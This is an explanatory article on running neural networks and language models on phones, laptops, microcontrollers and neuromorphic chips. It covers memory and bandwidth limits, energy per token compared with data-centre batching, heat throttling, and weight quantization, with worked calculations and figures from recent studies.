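# Running AI on low-power and neuromorphic chips outside data centres

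## Why run a neural network outside a data centre?

Edge AI, or on-device AI, means running trained neural networks on machines outside data centres, such as phones, laptops, cars, cameras, drones and medical implants. Their chips draw from less than a thousandth of a watt to tens of watts, while a large data-centre accelerator draws up to about 1,000. Most edge chips are ordinary digital processors with added circuits for neural networks. Neuromorphic chips, a smaller and largely experimental family, imitate features of the brain by placing memory beside computation and working only when a signal arrives.

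Phones have recognised wake words and faces locally for about a decade. Since late 2023 phone makers have also shipped language models, which write and summarise text. This made running models locally a concern for AI safety as well as engineering, because a developer can observe much less of what a model does on a million phones than on the developer's own servers.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its developers first train it by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the training examples. The weights usually stay fixed after that. Running the trained network on new input is called inference, and edge devices do little else with neural networks.

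An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. For example, a neuron with inputs 0.5 and 2.0, weights 0.8 and −0.3, and a constant of 0.4 computes (0.5 × 0.8) + (2.0 × −0.3) + 0.4 = 0.2. Many networks then replace negative totals with zero, but 0.2 is positive and stays unchanged. The result is called an activation, and it serves as input to neurons in the next layer. One multiplication followed by one addition is a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. This neuron needs two MACs, while a language model with 4 billion weights needs roughly 4 billion for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces.

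Precision is the number of bits the chip uses to store each weight or activation. Three bits can represent only eight values, for example −1 to 0.75 in steps of 0.25. Rounded to those values, the neuron's weights become 0.75 and −0.25, and its output changes from 0.2 to 0.275. Engineers accept such errors because fewer bits take less memory, and they can keep the errors small with methods described in a later section on quantization.

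The memory saved by using fewer bits per weight can determine whether a model fits on a device. The weights' size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, at about 32 gigabytes (GB) with 32 bits per weight, 16 GB with 16 bits and 8 GB with 8 bits. A typical laptop has 16 or 32 GB of memory, which must also hold the activations, the operating system and the user's other programs.

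### The devices

"The edge" covers machines whose power draw differs by a factor of more than 100,000. *Consumer Inference Systems*, a set of speed and quality tests by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, puts phones at 2 to 20 watts, and laptops and workstations at 15 watts to 2 kilowatts. The table's figures for the smaller chips, embedded modules and car computers are order-of-magnitude estimates for common products, not measurements.

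| Device | Typical memory | Typical power | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on sensor chip | Tens of kilobytes to about 1 megabyte | Under 1 milliwatt to a few milliwatts | Wake words, motion detection |
| Microcontroller | Hundreds of kilobytes to a few megabytes | Milliwatts to a few hundred milliwatts | Machine faults, simple gestures |
| Phone | 8–12 GB | 2–20 W | Dictation, summaries, short chats |
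| Laptop | 16–32 GB, more in expensive models | From 15 W | Writing help, coding help, document search |
| Embedded GPU module | 4–128 GB | About 7–130 W | Drones, robots, factory cameras |
| Car computer | Tens of GB | Tens to hundreds of watts | Lane keeping, automated driving |
| *For comparison:* top desktop gaming GPU | 32 GB | About 575 W | Games, larger local models |

A microcontroller with 1 megabyte of memory holds at most a million 8-bit weights, which is enough to tell a few spoken words apart but far too few for a chatbot. The table includes the gaming card because many claims about what "local" AI can do are based on it. The card needs a desktop computer and a wall socket, and draws more than fifty times the power of a busy phone.

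### Reasons to keep the model on the device

Response time is the usual first argument. A car at motorway speed covers about three metres in a tenth of a second, so a braking decision cannot wait for a distant server and a mobile network of uncertain quality. The argument is weaker for language models. Google sped up Gemini Nano v3, the language model built into its Pixel phones, by more than 50% on the Pixel 9 by having it predict several tokens at once, according to ケータイ Watch's *Pixel 9/10のAI処理が50％高速化、130MBのメモリー節約と電池持ちを改善するグーグル「Gemini Nano v3」新技術とは* (2026), but that figure compares the phone with its own earlier speed, not with a data centre. In laboratory tests reported in *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), an iPhone 16 Pro took 37 seconds per query with a 4-billion-weight model, and a workstation GPU took 2.5 seconds with the same model. A network round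 trip takes a fraction of a second, so the distant machine will often finish a long answer first. The phone keeps its advantage on short tasks and on anything that must react at a guaranteed speed.

A local model also works without a connection. In July 2026 Google released a version of Gemma 4 E2B for the Tensor chip in its phones. Gemma 4 E2B is an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with about 2 billion effective weights. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* that it plans trips, suggests recipes and carries out device commands offline on the Pixel 10. Offline use matters most where networks are poor, but the models may serve people in those places worst. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested what models know about teaching young children to read. Gemma 4 E2B scored 73.0% in English and 40.7% in Kiswahili.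 Qwen3.5 9B, the best model small enough for a phone or tablet, scored 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Kiswahili. Experts the researchers consulted guessed that a trained Kiswahili teacher would score 80–90%, but nobody ran that comparison.

Apple puts privacy first among its reasons. If the phone does the computing, a recording or message can stay on it. Apple's 2026 models include two that run on devices, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion. The larger one is kept in flash storage, and the device loads only the 1 to 4 billion weights that a given request needs. Harder requests still leave the phone for Apple's own servers, called Private Cloud Compute, which Apple promises neither store user data nor share it with anyone, including Apple. The privacy of those requests depends on how the servers are designed.

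Running the network on the device also saves bandwidth. An uncompressed high-definition video stream at 30 frames per second is about 1.5 gigabits per second (1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 24 bits × 30). Even compressed to 4 megabits per second, one camera produces about 43 GB a day. A camera that runs the network itself can send a few hundred bytes when a person appears and nothing otherwise. The European Space Agency's ΦSat-1 satellite, launched in 2020, used the same approach where bandwidth is far more limited. Its onboard network identified cloudy images so that the satellite would not have to use radio time on them.

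An app developer pays nothing per query to use Apple's larger on-device model, which any script on a recent Mac can call. The model runs on a chip the user has already paid for, and it uses little electricity. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) measured about 4 watts on the laptop's neural processing unit (NPU, a built-in accelerator for neural networks) while the model ran. At that rate, generating text non-stop for an hour uses 0.004 kilowatt-hours, far less than a cent's worth of electricity.

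Running models locally may not save money or energy for society as a whole. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million queries in which software sent each query either to one of four small models on an Apple M4 Max, a high-end desktop and laptop chip, or to a model of 235 billion weights in a data centre. When the software chose correctly 80% of the time, cost fell by 59% and energy by 64% compared with sending every query to the large model. Most of that saving came from using smaller models, which a cloud company can also host. With the same models and one query at a time, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the Apple chip. Batching, in which one reading of the weights serves many users, cut the B200's energy per query by a further factor of 12 to 20. These results support using small models to save energy, but give little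 support for running them locally.

A shortage of data-centre capacity could still lead to more AI running elsewhere. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as their informal view, and they call the comparison difficult.

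### What the data centre does better

The most obvious advantage of the cloud is size. A server can hold a model with hundreds of billions of weights and use it to process a long document. Apple tells app developers to route requests to Private Cloud Compute when they want stronger reasoning or a larger context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* (Ravi), a thread on Apple's developer site, gives the on-device window as about 4,000 tokens, or perhaps six to eight pages of English.

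Updates also reach users faster from the cloud. A cloud operator who finds a fault replaces the model on its servers, and every user gets the new one at their next request. A model on a device changes only when the device installs an update, which may be weeks later or never. App developers on Apple's platform cannot keep one version of the built-in model, so Ravi advises them to re-run their own tests to catch changes in its behaviour.

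The other advantage of central servers is that many users can share them. A phone's accelerator sits idle for most of the day, whereas a server chip can earn back its price around the clock by serving one user after another. Central servers also let the operator watch for misuse, which some people consider a benefit and others a drawback.

### How capable are local models?

The best-known estimate of how far local models trail the frontier comes from Epoch AI. In August 2025 it compared open models that fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, then priced under $2,500, with the best models of any kind. The local models matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier on two sets of exam-style questions, a composite index and a ranking by user votes. On the composite index, for example, the July 2025 version of Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024,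 a lag of just under eight months. Epoch warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks.

The August 2025 estimate seems to be the latest for consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work that runs to late October 2026, includes no newer one. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average, and in October it put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. These figures don't update the August 2025 estimate, because both cover open-weight models of any size, including ones far too large for a gaming card.

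Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models on real chat queries and a range of reasoning and exam questions. They counted a chat answer as a success if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a large open model's answer. The best single model succeeded on 71.3% of queries, up from 23.2% for the best model of 2023, but it has 120 billion weights and ran on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. The paper's headline figure of 88.7% assumes that the best model is always chosen for each query, which requires knowing the answers in advance. On an iPhone, a 4-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight succeeded on 38.0% of a smaller set of queries. Each query took 37 seconds at 9.5 watts, using about 350 joules. A 14 watt-hour phone battery holds about 50,000 joules, enough for roughly 140 such queries.

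Those models date from 2025, and small models have improved since. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, K2 Horizon 3.7B and MiniCPM5-2B now lead the models that fit easily on a phone. Other developers compress larger models to fit. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a model whose 27 billion weights would take up 54 GB at 16 bits each. PrismML compressed it to 3.9 GB so that it fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. The claims about its quality come from the company itself.

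*Beyond Scaling* (2026), a position paper in favour of local agents, argues that small models can already do most of what a personal assistant does, such as calling other apps, scheduling and summarising, at 30 to 80 tokens per second on current consumer chips. It concedes that they lag substantially in open-ended scientific reasoning, writing code from vague instructions and knowledge of the world. According to Simon, Apple similarly advises developers to use its on-device model for summarising, classifying and rewriting text, but to avoid it for basic maths, code and logical reasoning. In Simon's trial on 20 maths problems, Apple's model came last of four, although it used about a third of the energy of the best open model.

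Even on simple jobs, small models make mistakes that cloud models now largely avoid. *Less Is More* (2026) describes building a phone game in which a small model writes short hints. An app needs such output in a fixed format with named fields, but small models may translate the field names into another language, stop in the middle of a word, or put wrong content in a valid format. Wrong content is the worst of these for a developer because a format check doesn't catch it.

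Small models still perform far worse than frontier models on long tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) cites results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can configure systems or repair software by typing commands. The best frontier systems complete 87.4% of the tasks, while the strongest model with under 10 billion weights, the upper end of what a phone can hold, completes 28.8%. Part of the gap is due to unreliability. On an easier set of tasks, the small model Tmax-9B solved 55.1% on one attempt, but 84.0% at least once in 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, solved 72.8% on one attempt.

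Extra attempts help only if something can pick out a successful one, and the small models did this poorly. Given the same 32 attempts at each task, Tmax-9B picked a successful one 55.4% of the time and GLM-5.2 did so 64.6% of the time, while perfect selection would have reached 85.0%. The small models were also worse at predicting their own success. Qwen3.5-9B's estimates before starting averaged 38 percentage points above its actual success rate, compared with 13 points for GLM-5.2. A hybrid scheme in which a phone answers the easy queries and forwards the rest needs a way to decide which queries are easy, and Suvarna and colleagues found the small model's own estimate too unreliable for that.

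## What limits a model on a small chip?

A model on a small chip is limited by the amount of memory, the speed at which the chip can read it, the energy the work takes, and the heat that builds up when the work lasts more than a minute or two. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, an iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-billion-weight model took 37 seconds per query. The phone's NPU is rated at about 35 trillion operations per second, and at that rate the arithmetic for one token would take well under a millisecond. Most of the delay comes from moving weights out of memory.

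### Memory capacity

An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of working memory (DRAM), and a 4-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight would fill all of it. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) tested models of 1 to 4 billion weights on a Pixel 8 and an iPhone 14. The 16-bit versions needed more memory than the phones had available, so the study used versions with 2, 4 and 6 bits per weight. Even then, Qwen3 4B at 6 bits, with about 3 GB of weights, failed to finish its answers on the iPhone.

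Flash storage is much larger than RAM, but phones read it at only a few gigabytes per second. Reading 1.5 GB of weights from flash for every token would limit a phone to two or three tokens per second. This helps explain why Apple's 20-billion-weight model loads only a small part of its weights for each request.

Besides its weights, a language model keeps intermediate results in memory for every token in the conversation so far, so that the chip need not recompute them. This store is called the key-value cache, or KV cache. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token adds 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a "key" and a "value"), or 65,536 numbers, which take up about 131 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A conversation of 32,000 tokens then needs 4.2 GB of cache, slightly more than the model's own weights at 4 bits. *Glimpse* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents often go beyond tens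 of thousands of tokens in a session, because every tool call adds text to the context.

### Memory bandwidth

To produce one token, an ordinary language model uses every weight once. A phone chip has only a few megabytes of fast memory of its own, so it must read nearly all the weights from DRAM again for each token. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can read, therefore puts a ceiling on speed:

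tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Engineers shrink models for speed as much as to save space. For example, a model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 GB at 16 bits per weight. A phone that reads 60 GB per second from memory can generate at most 10 tokens per second with this model, because it has to read all the weights for each token. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 1.5 GB and the limit rises to 40 tokens per second.

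The table shows the same division for the 1.5 GB model on several chips. The bandwidths and the advertised arithmetic speeds, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), come from Fang and colleagues.

| Chip | Found in | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Advertised TOPS | Ceiling (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro | Phone | 51 | 35 | 34 |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | Phone | 77 | 45 | 51 |
| Nvidia Orin Nano | Robot | 68 | 20 | 45 |
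| Apple M3 | Laptop | 100 | 18 | 67 |
| Apple M4 | Laptop | 120 | 38 | 80 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Desktop computer | 1,008 | 660 | 672 |
| Nvidia H100 | Data centre | 3,350 | 1,979 | 2,233 |

A long conversation lowers the maximum speed, because the chip must also read the KV cache for each token it generates. At 60 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B could reach 15 tokens per second with an empty cache, but only about 7 with 32,000 tokens in it.

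Speculative decoding raises the maximum speed by getting more tokens from each reading of the weights. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. But when Fang and colleagues profiled this method with 32,000 tokens of context, the attention step of the checking, which reads the cache, took 71–77% of the time, even on a desktop card with more than ten times a phone's bandwidth. They propose an NPU that usually reads only the parts of the cache that the draft model weighted most heavily in its attention step, and from time to time re-checks its output against the whole cache. In their evaluation, it ran 1.33 to 1.74 times as fast as the best existing method.

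The formula gives only an upper limit on speed, and real devices can fall far below it. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 4 bits on two phones, a laptop and a small computer with an add-on NPU. The weights take up roughly 0.75 GB, so a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, which has the Snapdragon chip in the table, could in theory reach about 100 tokens per second, but it averaged 10.8. The test used the phone's graphics processor through general-purpose software, with settings chosen to keep the phone cool, so the result reflects the software and settings as well as the chip.

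### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The ceiling applies to generation, when the model produces tokens one at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip must fetch the weights again for each one. During prefill, the earlier stage in which the model reads the prompt, all the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for every token.

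With 4-bit weights, each byte holds two weights. Generation performs one MAC per weight, which counts as two operations, so it performs four operations per byte read. The Snapdragon in the table can perform about 580 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (45 trillion operations per second ÷ 77 billion bytes per second). Generation can therefore use less than 1% of the chip's advertised arithmetic speed. Processing a 150-token prompt takes 600 operations per byte, which is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so longer prompts are limited by arithmetic rather than memory.

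On the iPhone 16 Pro, Tummalapalli and colleagues measured an average of 607 tokens per second for reading the prompt (prefill) and 26 for writing the answer. Users notice the slow writing most when they ask for long answers. When the document is long and the answer is short, more of the work is prefill, which a faster processor does speed up.

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown over time. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

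### What an NPU does, and what TOPS leaves out

An ordinary processor uses most of its energy on work other than arithmetic. For each operation, it decodes an instruction, fetches the numbers from a small store called a register and writes the result back. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) describes how Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a data-centre chip from the 2010s, avoided much of this extra work. Many NPUs in phones use the same idea on a smaller scale.

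The TPU has a systolic array, which is a grid of 256 × 256 simple units. The chip first loads one weight into each unit. Activations then enter from one side and move across the grid one step at a time. Each unit multiplies the passing activation by its weight, adds the result to a running sum from the unit above, and passes both numbers on to its neighbours. Nothing returns to memory until the completed sums come out at the bottom, and the units need almost no instructions. According to Jouppi, the grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation by more than a factor of ten.

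This suits image recognition, where a network applies the same few weights at thousands of positions in a picture. It also suits prefill. During generation for one user, however, the chip uses each weight with only one activation before it needs the next, so most of the grid is idle.

TOPS figures measure the grid's speed when it is full, so they predict little about how fast a device writes text. The A17 Pro in the table has almost twice the M3's TOPS but half its ceiling. Part of the difference in TOPS may come from counting at different precisions, since makers choose which one to advertise. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested a more extreme case, the Hailo-10H, an NPU rated at 40 TOPS. If arithmetic were the only limit, it could generate about 13,000 tokens per second with their 1.5-billion-weight model. It generated 6.9, almost exactly the speed its maker publishes. They attribute the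 low speed mainly to the module's memory bandwidth, with some delay from passing work between the NPU and the host computer.

### Moving a number costs more than computing with it

Many papers on efficient AI estimate energy by counting operations and memory reads and multiplying each count by a constant. *STEP* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses typical values: 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule, pJ) per multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), 0.9 pJ per addition, and 3.12 pJ for each bit read from a 16 MB on-chip cache. Fetching an 8-bit weight from that cache takes 8 × 3.12, or about 25 pJ, more than five times the energy of the MAC.

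The gap is wider for an 8-bit network. The 4.6 pJ figure is for a MAC on 32-bit numbers, with 3.7 pJ for the multiplication and 0.9 pJ for the addition. These figures come from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz of Stanford University, which gave about 0.23 pJ for an 8-bit MAC. At 8 bits, fetching the weight therefore takes about 100 times as much energy as using it.

Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, confirm that Horowitz's numbers are for chips made on a 45-nanometre process at 0.9 volts. Manufacturers introduced that process in the late 2000s, and current phone chips are several generations newer. Lee and Bruck compare the numbers with Google's for a 7-nanometre chip. The energy for a 32-bit multiplication fell from 3.7 to 1.31 pJ, but reading 64 bits from standard DRAM stayed at about 1,300 pJ. One such read used to take as much energy as about 350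 multiplications and now takes as much as about 1,000. Applying the 45-nanometre numbers to a modern chip therefore overstates the energy used by arithmetic and the energy saved by doing less of it.

Fetching data from farther away takes more energy, mostly because sending a bit means charging a wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. Samsung (2023), which makes memory chips, illustrates this with relative energy figures from the 2016 paper on Eyeriss, an experimental accelerator. Compared with fetching a number from a register beside the arithmetic unit, fetching it from a neighbouring unit takes 2 times as much energy, from a shared buffer on the chip 6 times, and from DRAM 200 times. These ratios are the main argument for placing memory beside computation, as neuromorphic chips do.

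Phones use low-power DRAM, which sits close to the processor and needs less energy per bit than standard DRAM. Published figures for its energy use differ by a factor of two. *Any-Rate* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, uses 3.7 pJ per bit. Ma and Patterson give a rough figure of 3 watts for a module that delivers 51 GB/s, or about 7.4 pJ per bit.

### Energy per token and per battery charge

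For the 3-billion-weight model at 4 bits, each token requires reading 12 billion bits, which takes an estimated 44 millijoules (mJ) at 3.7 pJ per bit or 88 mJ at 7.4 pJ per bit. The arithmetic adds very little energy. *Any-Rate* assumes an experimental chip that performs 88 trillion operations per joule. The 6 billion operations for one token would take 0.07 mJ on that chip, and even a chip 100 times less efficient would need 7 mJ. By this estimate, the 50,000 joules in a 14 watt-hour phone battery would be enough for 570,000 to 1.1 million tokens.

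In tests, phones used considerably more energy than this method predicts. For the 1.5-billion-weight model that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested, it predicts 22 to 44 mJ per token, but they measured 146 mJ on the Galaxy S24 Ultra with the screen off, using the phone's own battery gauge, which is not very precise. At that rate the phone's 19 watt-hour battery would last for about 470,000 tokens, but the test used 7% of the battery for 20 answers of 646 tokens each, or about 185,000 tokens per charge. The difference seems to come from prefill, since under the test's settings the phone spent 91 seconds processing the prompt before each answer. The iPhone 16 Pro used 5% of its battery for 20 answers of 819 tokens each, or about 330,000 tokens per charge.

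The estimate is too low partly because it covers only memory reads and ideal arithmetic, while a working phone also has to power clocks, caches, control circuits and the rest of the system. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *EnerInfer* that the NPU was the main cause of rising temperature during generation on Huawei phones, and that memory contributed little heat. This is surprising for a task limited by memory, but a likely explanation is that the phone runs the NPU at its highest clock speed throughout by default, so it draws power even when it has no data to work on. The energy used per read is therefore a poor guide to a whole phone's consumption, although it does explain why generation is slow.

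### Why a shared server can use less energy

Batching lets a data centre read much less weight data per token. If B users each need a token, the chip reads each weight once and uses it B times, which divides the reading per token by B. For the 1.5 GB model, a batch of 100 users reduces reads from 1.5 GB to 15 MB per token.

Users in a batch share the model's weights, but the chip must still read each user's KV cache separately (*The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, 2026). Prefill also gains much less from batching than generation does, because it already reuses each weight across the whole prompt. In *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's prefill energy per prompt token stayed constant as batches grew, apart from waste caused by padding prompts to equal length.

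*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 models on two kinds of Nvidia data-centre chip. Larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five before the savings levelled off, but made each user wait longer. Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation with 512 users in a batch. On reasoning problems its answers were 11 times as long, so the caches filled the memory at 128 users and energy per token doubled to 0.312 joules.

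The server's conversation figure of 0.151 joules per token is nearly the same as the Galaxy's 0.146, but the server ran a model with about 20 times as many weights. The server's figure somewhat understates its energy use because it counts only the Nvidia chip, and such chips account for 50–70% of a data centre's power. Even with that figure doubled, the phone used far more energy per weight.

Guégain and Coignion made a fairer comparison by running the same small models on phones and on a server with an Nvidia A100 chip. They used six models at three precisions each, and measured the iPhone's energy use with a sensor wired between the battery and the phone. On average, the phones used about three times as much energy per token as the server did with batches of 100 prompts. When the server handled one prompt at a time, it used 5.4 times as much energy per token as it did with batches, which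 was more than the phones used. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found instead that an unshared Nvidia B200 did better than an unshared Apple laptop chip. Their server chip was newer, and models of 1 to 4 billion weights leave most of an A100 idle while it still draws power. In both comparisons, sharing made the biggest difference.

*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates that a single-user Mac Studio uses 3.7 to 6.4 times as much energy per query as cloud models. This is weaker evidence because the paper compares different models and takes its cloud energy figures from the literature.

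Guégain and Coignion estimated that local models also have a larger carbon footprint, 88–90% of which comes from manufacturing the phone. This result depends on how they assign the manufacturing emissions, which they spread over the 1,000 charging cycles a battery can take, as if people replaced their phones when the battery wore out. For someone who buys a new phone every two years regardless, the extra battery wear would matter much less.

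A phone with one user rarely has other requests to add to a batch. It could batch several attempts at the same question, such as the 32 attempts in Suvarna and colleagues' tests. Each extra attempt would use far fewer resources than the first, but would still need its own cache.

### Heat

A data centre has fans or liquid cooling, but a phone can only lose heat through its case. Zou and colleagues put the limit for a comfortable back surface at 42 °C. With the NPU and memory at full speed, their phone passed 42 °C within about 100 seconds and 45 °C within 200. To stay within its limits, a phone lowers its clock speeds or pauses the work.

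Tummalapalli and colleagues ran the same essay prompt 20 times on each device, with one second between runs. The iPhone 16 Pro started at 40 tokens per second, fell to about 25 by the fourth run and settled at 24, a loss of 41%. The Galaxy lost only 15% from its peak, but earlier runs with less cautious settings had forced its graphics processor down to a minimum speed. The Hailo NPU and its host computer together drew under 2 watts, and the NPU didn't slow down. The team tested one unit of each device in a room at about 22 °C, so a phone in a pocket or a car could do worse. A speed measured in a single short run applies only to a cool phone. Heat can also cause errors, which a later section covers.

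Running a chip more slowly can save energy, because it needs a lower voltage at a lower clock speed and its power falls with the square of the voltage. In Zou and colleagues' tests with Qwen2 1.5B, a 20% drop in speed let the NPU and memory produce 40% more tokens per joule. Users may not notice, since people read at about five tokens per second on average. EnerInfer, their software, predicts a model's speed and power at each combination of clock speeds and picks the most efficient one that is still fast enough. It improved the efficiency of the NPU and memory by up to 65% on phones, but cut the energy use of whole devices by at most 11%, because the rest of the device draws power for as long as the answer takes. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that a phone slowed by heat may use more energy in total because it takes longer to finish.

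### A microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes

The same limits apply to a microcontroller, but in different proportions. A microcontroller might have 320 kilobytes of working memory, 1 megabyte of flash and no DRAM. The weights stay in flash with the program, while the activations have to fit in working memory. For images, the activations are often the tighter limit.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image recognition, takes up 150 kilobytes. If the network's first layer halves the width and height and computes 32 values at each position, its output takes up 112 × 112 × 32 bytes, or 401 kilobytes. The network then doesn't fit in the chip's memory, however few weights it has. With an image of 96 × 96 pixels, the input takes up 28 kilobytes and the first layer's output 74, which leaves some memory free. But the smaller image has less detail, so the camera may still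 detect a person nearby but miss one across the street.

Suppose the smaller network needs 10 million MACs per image, and the chip performs 200 million per second while drawing 50 milliwatts. These are round numbers for illustration. Each image then takes 50 milliseconds and 2.5 mJ. A coin cell holds about 2,400 joules, so it would last 11 days at one image per second. At one image per hour, the network's average draw falls below a microwatt, and leakage in the sleeping chip uses more energy than the network does. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) makes the same point about devices that sleep most of the time. If the sleeping chip draws 10 microwatts, the cell would last about seven years, and a more efficient network would barely extend that.

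## How is a model made small enough to fit?

Developers shrink most on-device models by quantization, which stores weights or activations in fewer bits. They can also prune a network by removing weights that matter little, or distill it by training a smaller network to imitate it. A smaller model takes up less storage on any chip, but it saves time or energy only if the hardware can take advantage of the change.

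### Rounding weights to a grid

Quantization replaces each weight w with a small whole number q:

q = clamp(round(w ÷ s), lowest, highest)

The scale s is the spacing between neighbouring values on the grid. Clamping replaces any result outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. The device stores q, and multiplying q by s gives an approximation of the weight.

Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers. Developers often use only the 15 from −7 to 7, so that the range is symmetric around zero. With a scale of 0.1, the weight 0.34 is divided by 0.1 to give 3.4 and then rounded to 3, so the network computes with 0.3. The largest weight that can be represented at this scale is 0.7.

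Now suppose the same layer contains a single weight of 7.0. Clamping it to 0.7 would remove 90% of it, so the usual rule is to set the scale to the largest weight divided by 7, which is 1.0 here. The weight 0.34 then rounds to 0, as does every other weight between −0.5 and 0.5, which can be most of the layer.

The usual remedy is to split the weights into groups of, say, 32 neighbours and give each group its own scale. The outlier then reduces precision only in its own group, while the other groups keep a scale near 0.1. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, measured how much grouping helps in Llama 3.1 8B by dividing the largest value that shares a scale by the typical (root-mean-square) value. In the worst quarter of the network's weights, activations and training signals, this ratio was at least 12 with one scale per channel (a row of the weight table), at least 3.0 with groups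 of 32, and at least 2.4 with groups of 16.

The extra scales take up memory. If each weight takes b bits and each group of B weights shares an m-bit scale, the average is b + m/B bits per weight. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit, so a "4-bit" model averages 4.5 bits per weight, and one with 8 billion weights takes up 4.5 GB instead of 4.0. Groups of 64 lower the average to 4.25 bits but slightly increase the rounding error.

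### Weights alone, or activations too

Many local language models have 4-bit weights but 16-bit activations. The chip reads the small weights from memory and expands them to 16 bits before multiplying. This saves no arithmetic, but it speeds up generation because memory bandwidth is the limit. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) timed one such multiplication on an Nvidia data-centre GPU. With 4.25 bits per weight, it ran 3.7 times as fast as with 16 bits, close to the 3.8-fold reduction in weight size. With 1.25 bits, it ran 7.6 times as fast, well short of the possible 12.8, probably because unpacking the weights had become a bottleneck. The speed-up had disappeared by a batch size of 256 requests, where arithmetic was the limit. A phone with one user therefore benefits more from small weights than a busy server does.

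Speeding up prefill or image recognition requires using fewer bits for activations as well as weights, so that the chip can multiply low-precision numbers directly. This helps only on chips with circuits for those numbers. NorthPole, an IBM research chip for running networks in data centres, has circuits for 8-, 4- and 2-bit integers. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, rate a rack of 288 NorthPole cards at 60, 115 and 230 thousand trillion operations per second at those precisions, so halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. NorthPole also keeps all its weights on the chip, so a model with fewer bits per weight needs fewer cards.

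Activations are harder to round than weights because they change with every input and contain more outliers. A device can compute a new scale for each input, which takes time, or use one fixed in advance. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes a phone format with fixed activation scales. The format also uses one weight scale per channel because phone accelerators can process that layout directly, although a separate scale for each small group of weights would usually be more accurate.

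### Integers and small floating-point numbers

The integer grid above is evenly spaced. A floating-point format uses some of its bits for an exponent, which places values close together near zero and further apart away from it. The common 4-bit version can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. In the example with the outlier, its scale would be 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17. The weight 0.34 becomes 0.29 after division, rounds to 0.5 and comes back as 0.58. This is a poor approximation, but the integer grid rounded the same weight to 0.

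Floating-point circuits are larger than integer circuits, which matters most on cheap, low-power chips. In *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023), researchers at the phone-chip maker Qualcomm found 8-bit floating-point at least 50% less efficient than 8-bit integers in chip area and energy. Edge chips have mostly run 8-bit integers, while Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have circuits for 8-, 6- and 4-bit floating-point numbers.

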